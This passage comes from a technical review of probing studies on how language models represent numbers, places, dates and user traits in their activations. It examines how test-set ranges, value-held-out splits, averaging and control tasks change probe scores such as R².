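When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead used PLS, which picks a direction using the true numbers, the ratios rose to between 1.15 and 14.9. Fitting a probe to evenly spaced targets means searching for a direction along which the activations are also evenly spaced, and with thousands of dimensions such a direction can often be found. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence about the spacing along the directions where activations vary most.

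Length also accounts for some of the order. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same analysis on random strings of letters with roughly as many tokens as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the rank correlation between a string's length-based value and its position was 0.89, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between representations of all pairs of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which did not require choosing a direction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, these distances followed differences in logarithms more closely than differences in the numbers themselves at all 16 of the later layers. At the best layers of the Llama model, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variance in distance, while even spacing explained 14% to 32%. The number of digits mattered much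 less than magnitude. The results were similar for durations and physical distances, although both models performed at chance when asked which of two durations or distances was greater. Cacioli also fitted a ridge probe, which inevitably had an R² of 1.0 at every layer because it had 4,096 weights to fit only 26 values.

The probes of Zhu and colleagues predicted logarithms in every experiment, so their success is what a logarithmic number line would produce. It therefore conflicts less with these distances than Cacioli suggests. Cacioli reads it as evidence for a linear code, and reconciles the two by arguing that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

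AlQuabeh and colleagues extended their analysis to recalled facts, asking Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. They kept only the correct answers and fitted PLS to the activation at the question mark. The rank correlation for birth year was 0.84 in the larger model and 0.03 in the smaller one. For population it was about 0.63 in both.

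They also report strong compression for birth years in the larger model, where each gap between groups was about half the one before. Logarithmic spacing can't explain this, because the logarithm of the year is almost a straight line over a few centuries, but the grouping might. They divided the people into four "equally sized" groups. If this means equal numbers of people, the gaps would shrink even if the years were evenly spaced along a line, because celebrities' birth years cluster towards the present.

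### Separate digits

A model could also represent 375 as a 3, a 7 and a 5, with no overall magnitude. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, got this idea from the mistakes of Llama 3 8B. When the model added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the correct answer were 833, a model using a slightly noisy magnitude would write 831 or 834 more often than 633.

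Their probe places the ten possible values of each digit around a circle. For a digit d, two linear functions of the activation predict

cos(2πd/10) and sin(2πd/10)

and the angle between them gives the digit. Levy and Geva fitted these probes to 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. All digits were right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. The result for Llama is the more surprising one, because its tokenizer gives each number up to 999 a single token, so the model has to learn which digits the token contains.

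A single linear probe would do badly on a code that places each digit on a circle. It can recover the two coordinates of a point on the circle, but not the digit itself, because 9 lies next to 0. Even with a perfect, noise-free circle for each of three digits, the best linear probe for numbers from 0 to 999 would reach an R² of only 0.63, although the angles would determine every number exactly.

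Measured scores are higher than that. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, predicted numbers in the same range from early layers with an R² close to 1. The activations must therefore contain more than digit circles. Levy and Geva allow for several redundant codes.

They also tried to read the whole number as one point on a circle with 2,000 positions, and fewer than 1% of the answers were exactly right. This result is compatible with a very good linear probe. For numbers up to 2,000, a probe with an R² of 0.99 has a typical error of 58, so it would also get the exact number less than 1% of the time. A model needs to represent the digits to write 833 rather than 831, even if it also represents the number in other ways.

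An experiment by Zhu and colleagues on Mistral-7B, which tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, fits this account. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the 6 with one from a problem that had a 9 there. The model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. A linear probe can read the value of all the digits so far from the activation at a given digit, but replacing that activation changed the model's sum as if only that one digit had changed.

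### Helices and other periodic codes

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry moves the activation along a line as a grows, while each cosine and sine pair moves it around a circle. With one circle, this is an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. The period of 10 follows the last digit and the period of 2 separates odd from even.

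Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the shape by replacing the activation at the first number with the fitted helix and measuring how much the score of the correct sum recovered. In GPT-J, the real activation raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and a fit with nine principal components by 6.13. The helix did worse than principal components on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix leaves out.

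A linear probe for a would score well using only the line, and its score would not show that the circles exist. A different linear probe, such as a classifier for odd and even numbers, could find one of the circles. The probe for a might also work only over a limited range. In GPT-J, the direction of greatest variance has a sharp break at 100, so a probe fitted to two-digit numbers could be wrong on three-digit ones.

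Number vectors can have periodic structure without making a remainder linearly readable. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999, before any layer has processed them, and found signals with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They found the same periods in older word vectors such as GloVe and in how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on identical data. In a transformer, a linear classifier for the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the classifier scored at chance, although the signal with period 10 was stronger than in the transformer.

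A periodic signal can appear even when a classifier can't separate the groups, because it requires only that their averages differ. For example, numbers ending in 3 might lie slightly further along some direction than numbers ending in 2, with both groups widely scattered along it. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into its periods, will detect the difference in averages, but the groups overlap too much for any weighted sum to separate them. In the LSTM, the scatter within groups was largest along the directions that carried the signal. Separation also depends on the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, keeping how often each number appeared overall, a transformer still developed the periodic signals, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

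### Many quantities in the same directions

Even a short calculation involves many numbers. In 23 × 17 = 391, they include the operands, their digits, the partial product 3 × 7 = 21 and the carry of 2. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested 108 such quantities at five layers of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, using addition and multiplication problems that the models answered correctly. They could decode the quantity in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity.

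The criterion was lenient because it only required the average activations for different values to vary more than they did after the values were shuffled. With thousands of problems, even small differences would meet it. The figure doesn't measure how accurately a probe would predict values in new problems.

Depending on the model and task, between 78% and 91% of pairs of quantities had directions that overlapped more than expected by chance. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the partial product 21 determines both the last digit of 391 and the carry. A probe for the carry could therefore succeed by using the partial product.

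Kumar and colleagues checked for this by removing the directions of related quantities and fitting the shape of the activations again. If the evidence for the shape grew, they counted the shape as belonging to the quantity. The evidence grew in only 19% of 1,330 cases, and in none of the 217 involving answer digits or carries. The rule is strict, since a quantity fails whenever the evidence shrinks, even if most of it remains. Only 46 cases passed all four tests, which also required a clearly identified shape and an effect on the model's answer.

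The best-supported shape was nearly always a helix whose radius changes with the number or a torus, which combines two circles. These measurements come from the equals sign at the end of the problem, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix for the number a at that number itself, so both results can be right.

### Differences between numbers

A prompt can also determine a number without containing it. Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences such as 403, 405, 400, whose successive differences are 2 and −5. The differences repeated later in the sequence, and the model had to use them to predict the next number. From about layer 8 onward, OLS probes recovered a difference from the activation at the later of its two numbers, with an R² above 0.8 on held-out sequences. No single token contains this value, so the model must have combined two numbers to produce it.

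The R² of 0.8 probably understates the true linear relationship. Chowdhury and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to only 4,500 sequences. According to textbook theory, a fit with so few more examples than weights has about 11 times the error of the best possible linear probe. With that best probe, the unexplained share of the variance would fall from 0.2 to about 0.02.

The small amount of data also weakens their control. Probes that tried to read the difference from a token near the end of the sequence had negative R², and they concluded that the model stores the difference only at its own position. But with this little data, the probes would have had negative R² even at a token where an ideal linear probe could explain 90% of the variance. Ridge regression or more sequences would make the comparison informative.

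### Numbers the model is about to write

Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time. If a probe can read the whole number from the activation just before the first digit, the model may have computed the answer in advance.

Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes could predict a model's answer to an addition problem from the last token of the prompt, again on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't prove that the model had already computed the sum, because a probe could score well by reading the two inputs. When two numbers have similar sizes, the logarithm of their sum is close to the average of their logarithms plus a constant. The evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark is harder to explain that way. At some layers of GPT-J, a helix for the sum, built from nine functions, reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors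 in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar development in three-digit addition, where activations just before the answer show no clear grouping by digit at layer 15 but form clusters around a circle at layer 25.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) applied probing to forecasting in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue, sampled 100 continuations, and trained probes to predict their mean and median from activations at the end of the prompt. The probes were small neural networks that took activations from the last eight layers together as input, so the results show decodability in general rather than linear decodability. One part of the probe predicted the order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy, and another predicted the value on that scale.

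For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's mean squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.260 for always guessing the average of the training data. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.98. Using the average of the series in the prompt as the guess, which requires no language model, would give an R² of about 0.87.

The probes could also predict how much the model's forecasts would vary. On synthetic series, the intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's samples contained about 91%. On real series, they contained 82% when the probes were trained on other collections of real series, and 68% when the probes were trained only on synthetic series.

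Piskorz and colleagues conclude that much of the model's numerical reasoning happens before it writes the first digit. But a nonlinear probe that reads eight layers might do some of the forecasting itself, since the activations also contain information about the input series. A network trained to predict the same forecasts from the raw series would show how much the activations add.

### A user's age and economic status

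User traits differ from numerals because the prompt often contains only hints of them and because researchers nearly always treat them as categories. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers to probe for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes' accuracy on Llama-2-Chat-13B ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the four traits, according to *How High Is 0.6?*, and simple text counts do nearly as well on all four.

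Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used newer models and a harder test. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and whether they were rich or poor, and also described someone else, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." Age was not among the traits. Given a random rich user and a random poor one, linear classifiers on the last token's activations identified the rich user over 98% of the time in Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and over 92% of the time in the much smaller OLMo2-1B.

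They then applied the same probes to prompts in which users mentioned only their occupation. The rich-or-poor score had a rank correlation with the occupation's median hourly wage of 0.70 in GPT-OSS, 0.43 in Magistral and 0.40 in Qwen3. The gender score correlated more strongly with the share of women in each occupation, at 0.79 to 0.87. This transfer is better evidence than accuracy on the original prompts, because the words "rich" and "poor" no longer appear. It shows that the models associate occupations with social class, but not that they infer anything about a particular user's finances, since everyone who names the same job would get much the same score.

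The associations also varied by type of item. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the GPT-OSS probe with a survey in which Americans rated everyday items from poor to rich. The probe ordered 89% of vehicle pairs the same way as the survey, but only 53% of musical style pairs and 51% of clothing pairs (chance is 50%).

A classifier's score can rank users, as it did with wages, but it has no unit such as years or dollars. A probe fitted to age in years might not be much better. If users' ages were spread evenly from 0 to 80, a probe that detected only which of four 20-year brackets a user was in could predict the middle of that bracket and reach an R² of 0.94. To show that activations carry finer information about age, an experimenter would have to score the probe within each bracket.

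## How the choice of values and splits changes the score

When building a test set, an experimenter chooses which values to include, how many prompts to write for each, and which examples to hold out of the fit. Any of these choices can change R² a great deal, even though the model and its activations stay the same.

### The spread of the tested values

Suppose a height probe has a root-mean-square error of 5 cm at every height. Heights spread evenly from 140 to 200 cm have a variance of 60²/12, or 300 cm², so R² is 1 − 25/300, or 0.92. An even spread from 160 to 180 cm has a variance of only 33 cm², and the same probe scores 0.25. It would score 0.73 on the earlier example of a mixed population of men and women, where the variance is 91 cm².

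The spacing of the grid has a smaller effect. A grid with a value at every centimetre from 140 to 200 gives the 0.92 above, while testing only people of 140 and 200 cm gives 0.97, because every tested value is as far from the mean as the range allows. Range can have an extreme effect for places, since a probe with a typical error of 10 km would be almost perfect on a world map but useless within New York City.

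The range effect also appears in real data. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz scored probes for year of death separately on historical figures who had a ready-made vector for their Wikipedia article and on figures who did not. R² was lower for the second group, at 0.68 instead of 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and 0.60 instead of 0.73 for Pythia-2.8B. Barenholtz notes that part of the difference is mechanical, because the second group's death years varied less, with a standard deviation of 396 years instead of 482. Converted back into years, the scores give Pythia a typical error of about 250 years in both groups, so the narrower range accounts for its whole drop. Llama-2's typical error was about 204 years for the first group and 224 for the second.

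### Dollars and log dollars

Wealth varies so widely that switching between dollars and log dollars can reverse a result. For example, imagine seven people with fortunes of $1,000, $10,000 and so on up to $1 billion, and a probe that gets the billionaire exactly right but predicts $10 million for everyone else. Its R² is 0.99 in dollars, because its errors on the smaller fortunes are small compared with the spread that the billionaire creates. In log dollars, the same predictions score −0.11. A second probe that is exactly right about the six smaller fortunes but predicts $2 billion for the largest would score −0.20 in dollars and above 0.99 in log dollars.

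The unit also matters if the activations follow a logarithmic scale, as some of the evidence on written numbers suggests. If one direction encoded the exact logarithm of these seven fortunes, the best linear probe for dollars would still reach an R² of only 0.44. For evenly spread numbers, the loss depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest. A linear probe that predicts a number from its exact logarithm would reach an R² of 0.99 on numbers from 100 to 200, 0.93 from 100 to 1,000 and 0.77 from 1 to 1,000. Testing only a narrow range of numbers can therefore make a logarithmic code look linear.

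### Repeated values and lookup tables

A value grid usually has many prompts for each value, so a random split puts every value in both the training and the test data. The same thing happens with data about real people. The 8,000 people in the birth-year data of Emneby and colleagues had 100 different birth years, or about 80 people per year.

A probe can succeed by working as a lookup table. Suppose we average the activations for each height from 140 to 200 cm in steps of 1 cm, which gives 61 averages. These are affinely independent if none of them lies in the smallest flat space containing the others. This requires at least 60 dimensions, and an activation with 4,096 entries has more than enough. If the averages are affinely independent, some choice of weights and constant will fit any set of labels exactly. The experimenter could shuffle the heights, relabeling 150 cm as 187 and 151 cm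 as 142, for example, and still find a probe that fits all 61 averages perfectly.

Single activations scatter around these averages, but a probe can still work as a lookup table despite the noise. Suppose a model gives each height its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the signal along it is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. These activations don't encode that 171 lies between 170 and 172. A probe for height needs weight on all 61 directions and picks up noise from each, which adds an error of 61/400, or about 15%, of the variance in height. Its R² on new prompts is therefore 0.85, whether the heights are correct or shuffled. If a height was missing from the training data, the probe has no weight on its direction and predicts a value near the mean, so R² on missing heights falls slightly below zero.

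A value-held-out split, which keeps all prompts for some heights out of the fit, exposes a probe that acts as a lookup table. A shuffled-value control does too, if the experimenter shuffles whole values so that all the 150-cm prompts get the same wrong height. If each prompt instead gets its own random height, no lookup table can fit the labels, so the control scores near zero whatever the model encodes. The experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the real score reflects an ordered scale.

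Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, used a value-held-out split on number vectors from older language systems. They fitted a probe to a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for five random splits. They reported root-mean-square errors, which can be converted to R² because the standard deviation of each range is known.

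| Vectors | R², 0 to 99 | R², 0 to 999 | R², 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | −0.070 | −0.029 | 0.003 |
| GloVe | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| BERT | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.978 |
| Untrained character network | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With random vectors, a probe can only memorize the numbers it was trained on, so it fails on unseen ones. GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it, does very well. These results appear to come from a three-layer probe. A linear probe was competitive on numbers up to 99 but got worse on numbers up to 999, especially with BERT, an early transformer.

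The untrained character network shows a limit of the test. Its weights were random, but it received each number's digits as input, and 3,471 shares most of its digits with 3,472. A value-held-out split rules out a lookup table but not cues that neighbouring values share in their spelling.

The number of distinct values also limits the precision of such a test. With 61 heights, a test set of 20% contains 12 values, and if those 12 are unrepresentative, testing on thousands of prompts about them does not correct the score. Wallace and colleagues warn on their code page that single runs vary a lot, and they recommend reporting the mean or median of several.

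### Forty numbers and forty-five cities

If each value occurs only once, a random split is also a value-held-out split. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40. In each model, they searched for the neuron whose activity correlated best with n on the training numbers. On held-out numbers, that neuron's correlation with n, averaged over five random splits, ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models.

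This result is evidence that magnitude is readable between the training values. It does not show whether magnitude is readable for numbers above 40, because a held-out number nearly always had training numbers on both sides. It also does not give the R² of a linear probe. A probe could do better than the best single neuron by combining many neurons, but errors of scale and offset, which a correlation ignores, would lower its R².

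Wu and colleagues also fitted ridge probes to the coordinates of 45 large cities, using the prompt "The city of" followed by the name. Held-out R² for latitude and longitude ranged from about 0.43 to 0.68 across all 17 models, and was near zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. Shuffling city by city is the right control here because each city occurs only once.

These scores are far below those of Gurnee and Tegmark. Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.56 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, while the older Llama-2-70B reached 0.91 on the much larger set of world places. With five-fold testing, each fit had only 36 cities from which to learn thousands of weights, so the lower scores probably do not mean that the newer model knows less geography. The small sample may also hide any effect of model size. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.53 and 0.67, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.58 and 0.45. The test includes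 models released in 2025, among them Qwen3, but we cannot tell from its scores whether they represent geography better than Llama-2 does.

### Values along a curve

A linear probe can score very well on values that follow a curve. To illustrate, suppose the activations for heights from 140 to 200 cm lie evenly spaced along a semicircle, so that each centimetre is 3 degrees of arc. The best linear probe predicts

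ĥ = 170 + 24.3 · sin(3° · (h − 170))

where h is the true height in centimetres. Its R² is 0.986, with a typical error of about 2 cm. The errors follow a pattern, since the probe predicts 187 for a height of 185 and 194 for a height of 200, but the score alone gives no hint of it. If the same heights instead went all the way round a circle, the best R² would be 0.61.

The probe fails beyond the ends of the semicircle. If the curve continues in the same way, the probe predicts the same height for a person of 215 cm as for a person of 185 cm, and it predicts 170 cm for a person of 230 cm. Holding out random heights inside the range would not reveal this, because the probe interpolates well there. The experimenter would have to test heights outside the range or plot the errors against the true values.

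A code can also fail across a gap in the middle of the range. In every model, Wu and colleagues found neurons that respond most to a mid-range number and less to smaller and larger ones. Imagine a model that represents height only through such neurons, each active within about 5 cm of the height it responds to most. A probe fitted on a 1-cm grid with 171 cm left out could still predict that height, because neurons that respond to 170 and 172 cm also respond to 171. But if the probe were fitted without any heights from 160 to 180 cm, the neurons active at 170 cm would have no fitted weights, and the prediction there would be meaningless. Holding out random values therefore tests only whether a code is smooth over distances similar to the grid spacing. Testing it over longer distances requires leaving out a whole block of values.

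Wallace and colleagues fitted probes to 80% of the integers from −500 to 500 and plotted predictions for all integers from −2,000 to 2,000. The predictions were accurate inside the training range and failed outside it. The relationship between the vectors and the numbers may change beyond 500, or the probe may have been at fault, since multi-layer probes often extrapolate badly even from simple inputs. NAQANet, a question-answering system, also extrapolated poorly. When Wallace and colleagues added random numbers from 1 to 20 to the figures in its test paragraphs, its score on questions about the largest or smallest item fell by 3.6 points. When they multiplied the figures by numbers from 11 to 100, the score fell by 35.7 points.

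### Probe vectors for nine averages

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity not given in the prompt, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, long lists of integers drawn from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its activations must carry something like an estimate of the mean.

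The experiment used nine distributions, with means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and a standard deviation of 100. At each layer, a linear classifier predicted which distribution an activation came from. Its accuracy on held-out activations was 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. The activations formed a smooth, visibly curved path as the mean increased.

The accuracy depends heavily on the spacing of the grid. Suppose someone averages 100 of the numbers and picks the nearest mean on the grid. The average has a standard error of 10, so with a step of 50 this person would be right about 99% of the time. For means that are not at either end of the grid, the accuracy would fall to 38% with a step of 10 and 20% with a step of 5. A model that kept a perfect average of the numbers could do no better. Errors in the decoded mean, measured in the same units as the mean, would not change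 with the step in this way.

Because all nine means occurred in both parts of the split, the accuracy could come from a lookup table. Sarfati and colleagues found stronger evidence in the classifier's weights. The classifier has one weight vector for each mean, and the vectors for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions. Interpolating between the vectors for 300 and 400 also gave a vector similar to the trained one for 350. There would be no reason to expect this with unrelated categories such as cats and raccoons.

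The interpolation is still a weaker test than a value-held-out split. One joint fit produced all nine vectors, so the data for 350 also influenced the vectors for 300 and 400. Sarfati and colleagues also compared the vectors' directions, not their predictions. Two random vectors with 2,048 entries have a typical cosine similarity of 0.02, and an interpolated vector could be far more similar to the trained one than that and still not classify well.

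They also report that probes work only locally. A classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the grid, which they take as a sign of curvature. The drop in accuracy would indicate curvature only if they moved the classifier's threshold for each new pair. Otherwise, accuracy would drop even on a straight line, because a threshold at 325 puts both 600 and 650 on the same side and gives 50% accuracy. The plots of the activations are better evidence for the curve.

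### Averaged and interpolated activations

Researchers often average the activations for each value before studying how the values are arranged. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, traced their curve through such averages when they tried to change the model's predictions. Averaging removes noise, so a probe scored on averages can look much better than one scored on single prompts.

Suppose an activation carries the value plus independent noise of equal variance. The best linear prediction from one prompt has an R² of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. If the experimenter averages ten prompts for each value, the noise variance falls to a tenth, and R² rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. With 100 prompts it would be 0.99. Averaging does not improve the model's representation of the value, and the model has no access to the averages because it processes one prompt at a time. The probe may also become worse at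 reading single prompts, because weights fitted to the averages are too large for the noisier activations. Here, a probe fitted to averages of ten prompts has an R² of only 0.17 on single ones.

Averaging helps less if the prompts share their noise. If ten prompts differ only in the person's name, the surrounding words may affect all ten activations in the same way, and averaging over more names won't remove that effect. The experimenter would have to vary the wording as well.

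An experimenter might also fill in a coarse grid by interpolating linearly between the averages of neighbouring cells and testing the probe on the interpolated points. A linear probe's prediction at each point is a weighted average of its predictions for the two cells, so the errors partly cancel. If the two cells have independent errors of equal variance, the error variance at a fraction t of the way between them is (1 − t)² + t² times that of a single cell. This factor averages two-thirds over all values of t, so a probe with an R² of 0.70 on the original cells would score about 0.80 on the interpolated points, although the experimenter collected no new activations. On a grid of two attributes, such as height and age, interpolating in both directions reduces the error variance to four-ninths of its original value. Interpolation also makes the sample look larger than it is.

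### Leaving out countries and centuries

The latitude probe described earlier, which recognises only countries, is also a lookup table. It would reach an R² of 0.96 on the world places in Barenholtz's analysis. A random split gives this probe a high score because every sizeable country has places in the training data.

To test for it, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one block at a time (a country, a state, a New York borough, a century, a decade or a year) from the training data, fitted the probe to the rest, and tested it on the missing block. They measured proximity error, for which lower is better and random guessing gives 0.5.

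| Data | Block left out | Llama-2-7B, normal split | Llama-2-7B, block left out | Llama-2-70B, normal split | Llama-2-70B, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
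| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe did almost as well as before on dates. It did much worse on world places, though still far better than random, and came close to random on New York. It placed the held-out countries in roughly the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

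Features for regions larger than a country would be enough to explain the scores, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, although a probe could not have located a missing country if the model had only a separate feature for each one. If a probe put every place in the right continent and otherwise guessed, about half of the predictions for a continent would fall closer to a given place's true location than that place's own prediction. Weighting the continents by their share of the dataset gives a rough average proximity error of 0.12. The probes' error on missing countries was 0.16 to 0.17, which is no better.

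Gurnee and Tegmark also left out one kind of entity at a time, such as all natural landmarks, to check that the probe was not adding up separate directions for each kind. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures, but it rose from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. The probe still ordered these works well by date, so it had mostly shifted all the predicted dates earlier or later. Films and songs in the dataset have different average dates, so a probe trained on only one kind can learn the wrong constant for the other. Such a shift would not affect a rank correlation, which Buckmann and colleagues used to score their probes on counties from held-out states.

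### Leaving out continents and periods

Barenholtz used much larger blocks on the same data. For places, Barenholtz left out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn, then computed R² on the combined predictions for all five, because coordinates vary less within one continent and R² there would be hard to interpret. With a random split, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for both latitude and longitude, and Pythia-2.8B scored 0.75 and 0.79. With continents left out, Llama-2's scores fell to −0.22 and −0.64, and Pythia's to −0.31 and −0.74.

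The errors were largest for continents at the edge of the map. When the Americas were left out of the probe's training data, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, enough to put a typical American place in the eastern hemisphere. The probe had to predict longitudes further west than almost any in its training data. For Africa, which has other continents to its north and east, the median error was 17 degrees.

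The benchmark for this test should be below zero. R² compares the probe with the mean of all places, which can't be calculated from the training data when the Americas are left out. Suppose there are five groups of equal size, each concentrated at a single value. A probe that always guesses the mean of the four groups in its training data will miss the fifth by 5/4 of that group's distance from the overall mean, which gives an R² of 1 − (5/4)², or −0.56. This figure is only a guide, because continents differ in size and have some spread. Compared with it, the scores suggest that the longitude probes learned almost nothing that applies to a new continent, while the latitude probes learned a little.

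A failed extrapolation also does not prove that the activations lack a usable map. Many different directions may predict longitude about equally well within the four remaining continents, some of them by distinguishing countries. Ridge regression favours directions with smaller weights, so it may not select one that would have extended to the Americas.

For historical figures, Barenholtz divided the death years into five periods with roughly equal numbers of people and left out each in turn.

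| Period left out | Median error, Pythia-2.8B (years) | Median error, Llama-2-7B (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 328 | 337 |
| None (random split) | 139 | 101 |

The combined R² was 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2, compared with 0.68 and 0.78 for a random split. Guessing the mean of the other four periods would give roughly −0.45 if the periods accounted for four-fifths of the variance, so the probes learned something about time that carried over to unseen periods.

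Most of the loss came from the earliest and latest periods. For the three middle periods, Llama-2's errors were close to its error on a random split, which agrees with the small effect Gurnee and Tegmark found when they left out single centuries. The probe placed people who died after 1814 more than three centuries too early, at dates similar to those of the people it had been fitted to. Each middle period is a little over 200 years long, so always guessing its midpoint would give a median error of about 55 years. The probes placed people in roughly the right period but were less accurate than that guess.

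The same kind of split is useful when a language model has written the test data. *How High Is 0.6?* reports a text-only classifier for user traits, trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.90 for the four traits, down from at least 0.92 when the training and test conversations came from the same mixture. The classifier had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. A probe on activations could learn the same style, and a random split of mixed conversations would not reveal it.

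### Grids of height, age and wealth

No published study appears to vary a person's height, age or wealth over a grid of values in prompts and fit a linear probe to the activations. The closest work is on adjectives. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) describes a fictional athlete, Jack, in sentences such as "Jack is strong". It tests how likely a model is to take such a sentence to mean that Jack's strength exceeds a threshold, with thresholds from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. These thresholds form a grid of values, but the study measures the model's output probabilities, not its activations. A second experiment adds Jack's league, since a strong player in one league might be average in another.

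*Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024) uses internal representations to rank adjectives such as "warm" and "hot" by how closely their vectors align with a direction for intensity. The direction comes from the mildest and most extreme adjectives in a separate dataset, so the test measures whether one direction works for new words. But the adjectives are only ordered and have no numeric values, so R² cannot be computed for them.

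A high R² on a grid of sentences such as "Jack is 180 cm tall" could also come from a probe that decodes the written number rather than height, since linear probes decode written numbers very well. An experimenter could check this by applying the probe to "Jack weighs 180 pounds" or "Jack owns 180 books". If its predictions still followed the number, the probe would not be specific to height.

A more demanding test would fit the probe to sentences with numbers and apply it to sentences without them, such as "Jack has to duck under most doorways". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a test of this kind by fitting a probe to stated wealth and applying it to occupations. For height, the experimenter would need human estimates of how tall each description makes a person sound. The probe would also have to account for the comparison group, because a tall jockey may be shorter than a short basketball player.

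## How much of the score the text alone explains

Testing a probe on new people and places shows whether its weights carry over to unseen names, but the names themselves can contain clues to the attribute. A village whose name ends in "-ovo" is probably in a Slavic country, and a man called Æthelstan probably died before 1100. A probe can learn such rules from its training labels without a language model. To measure what the model contributes, researchers fit the same kind of probe to a simpler input than the model's activations and compare the scores.

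### Random labels as a control

The first widely used control addressed the probe's capacity rather than clues in the text. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

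A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, which gives it a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra capacity helped it memorise far more of the random tags but hardly improved its accuracy on the real ones.

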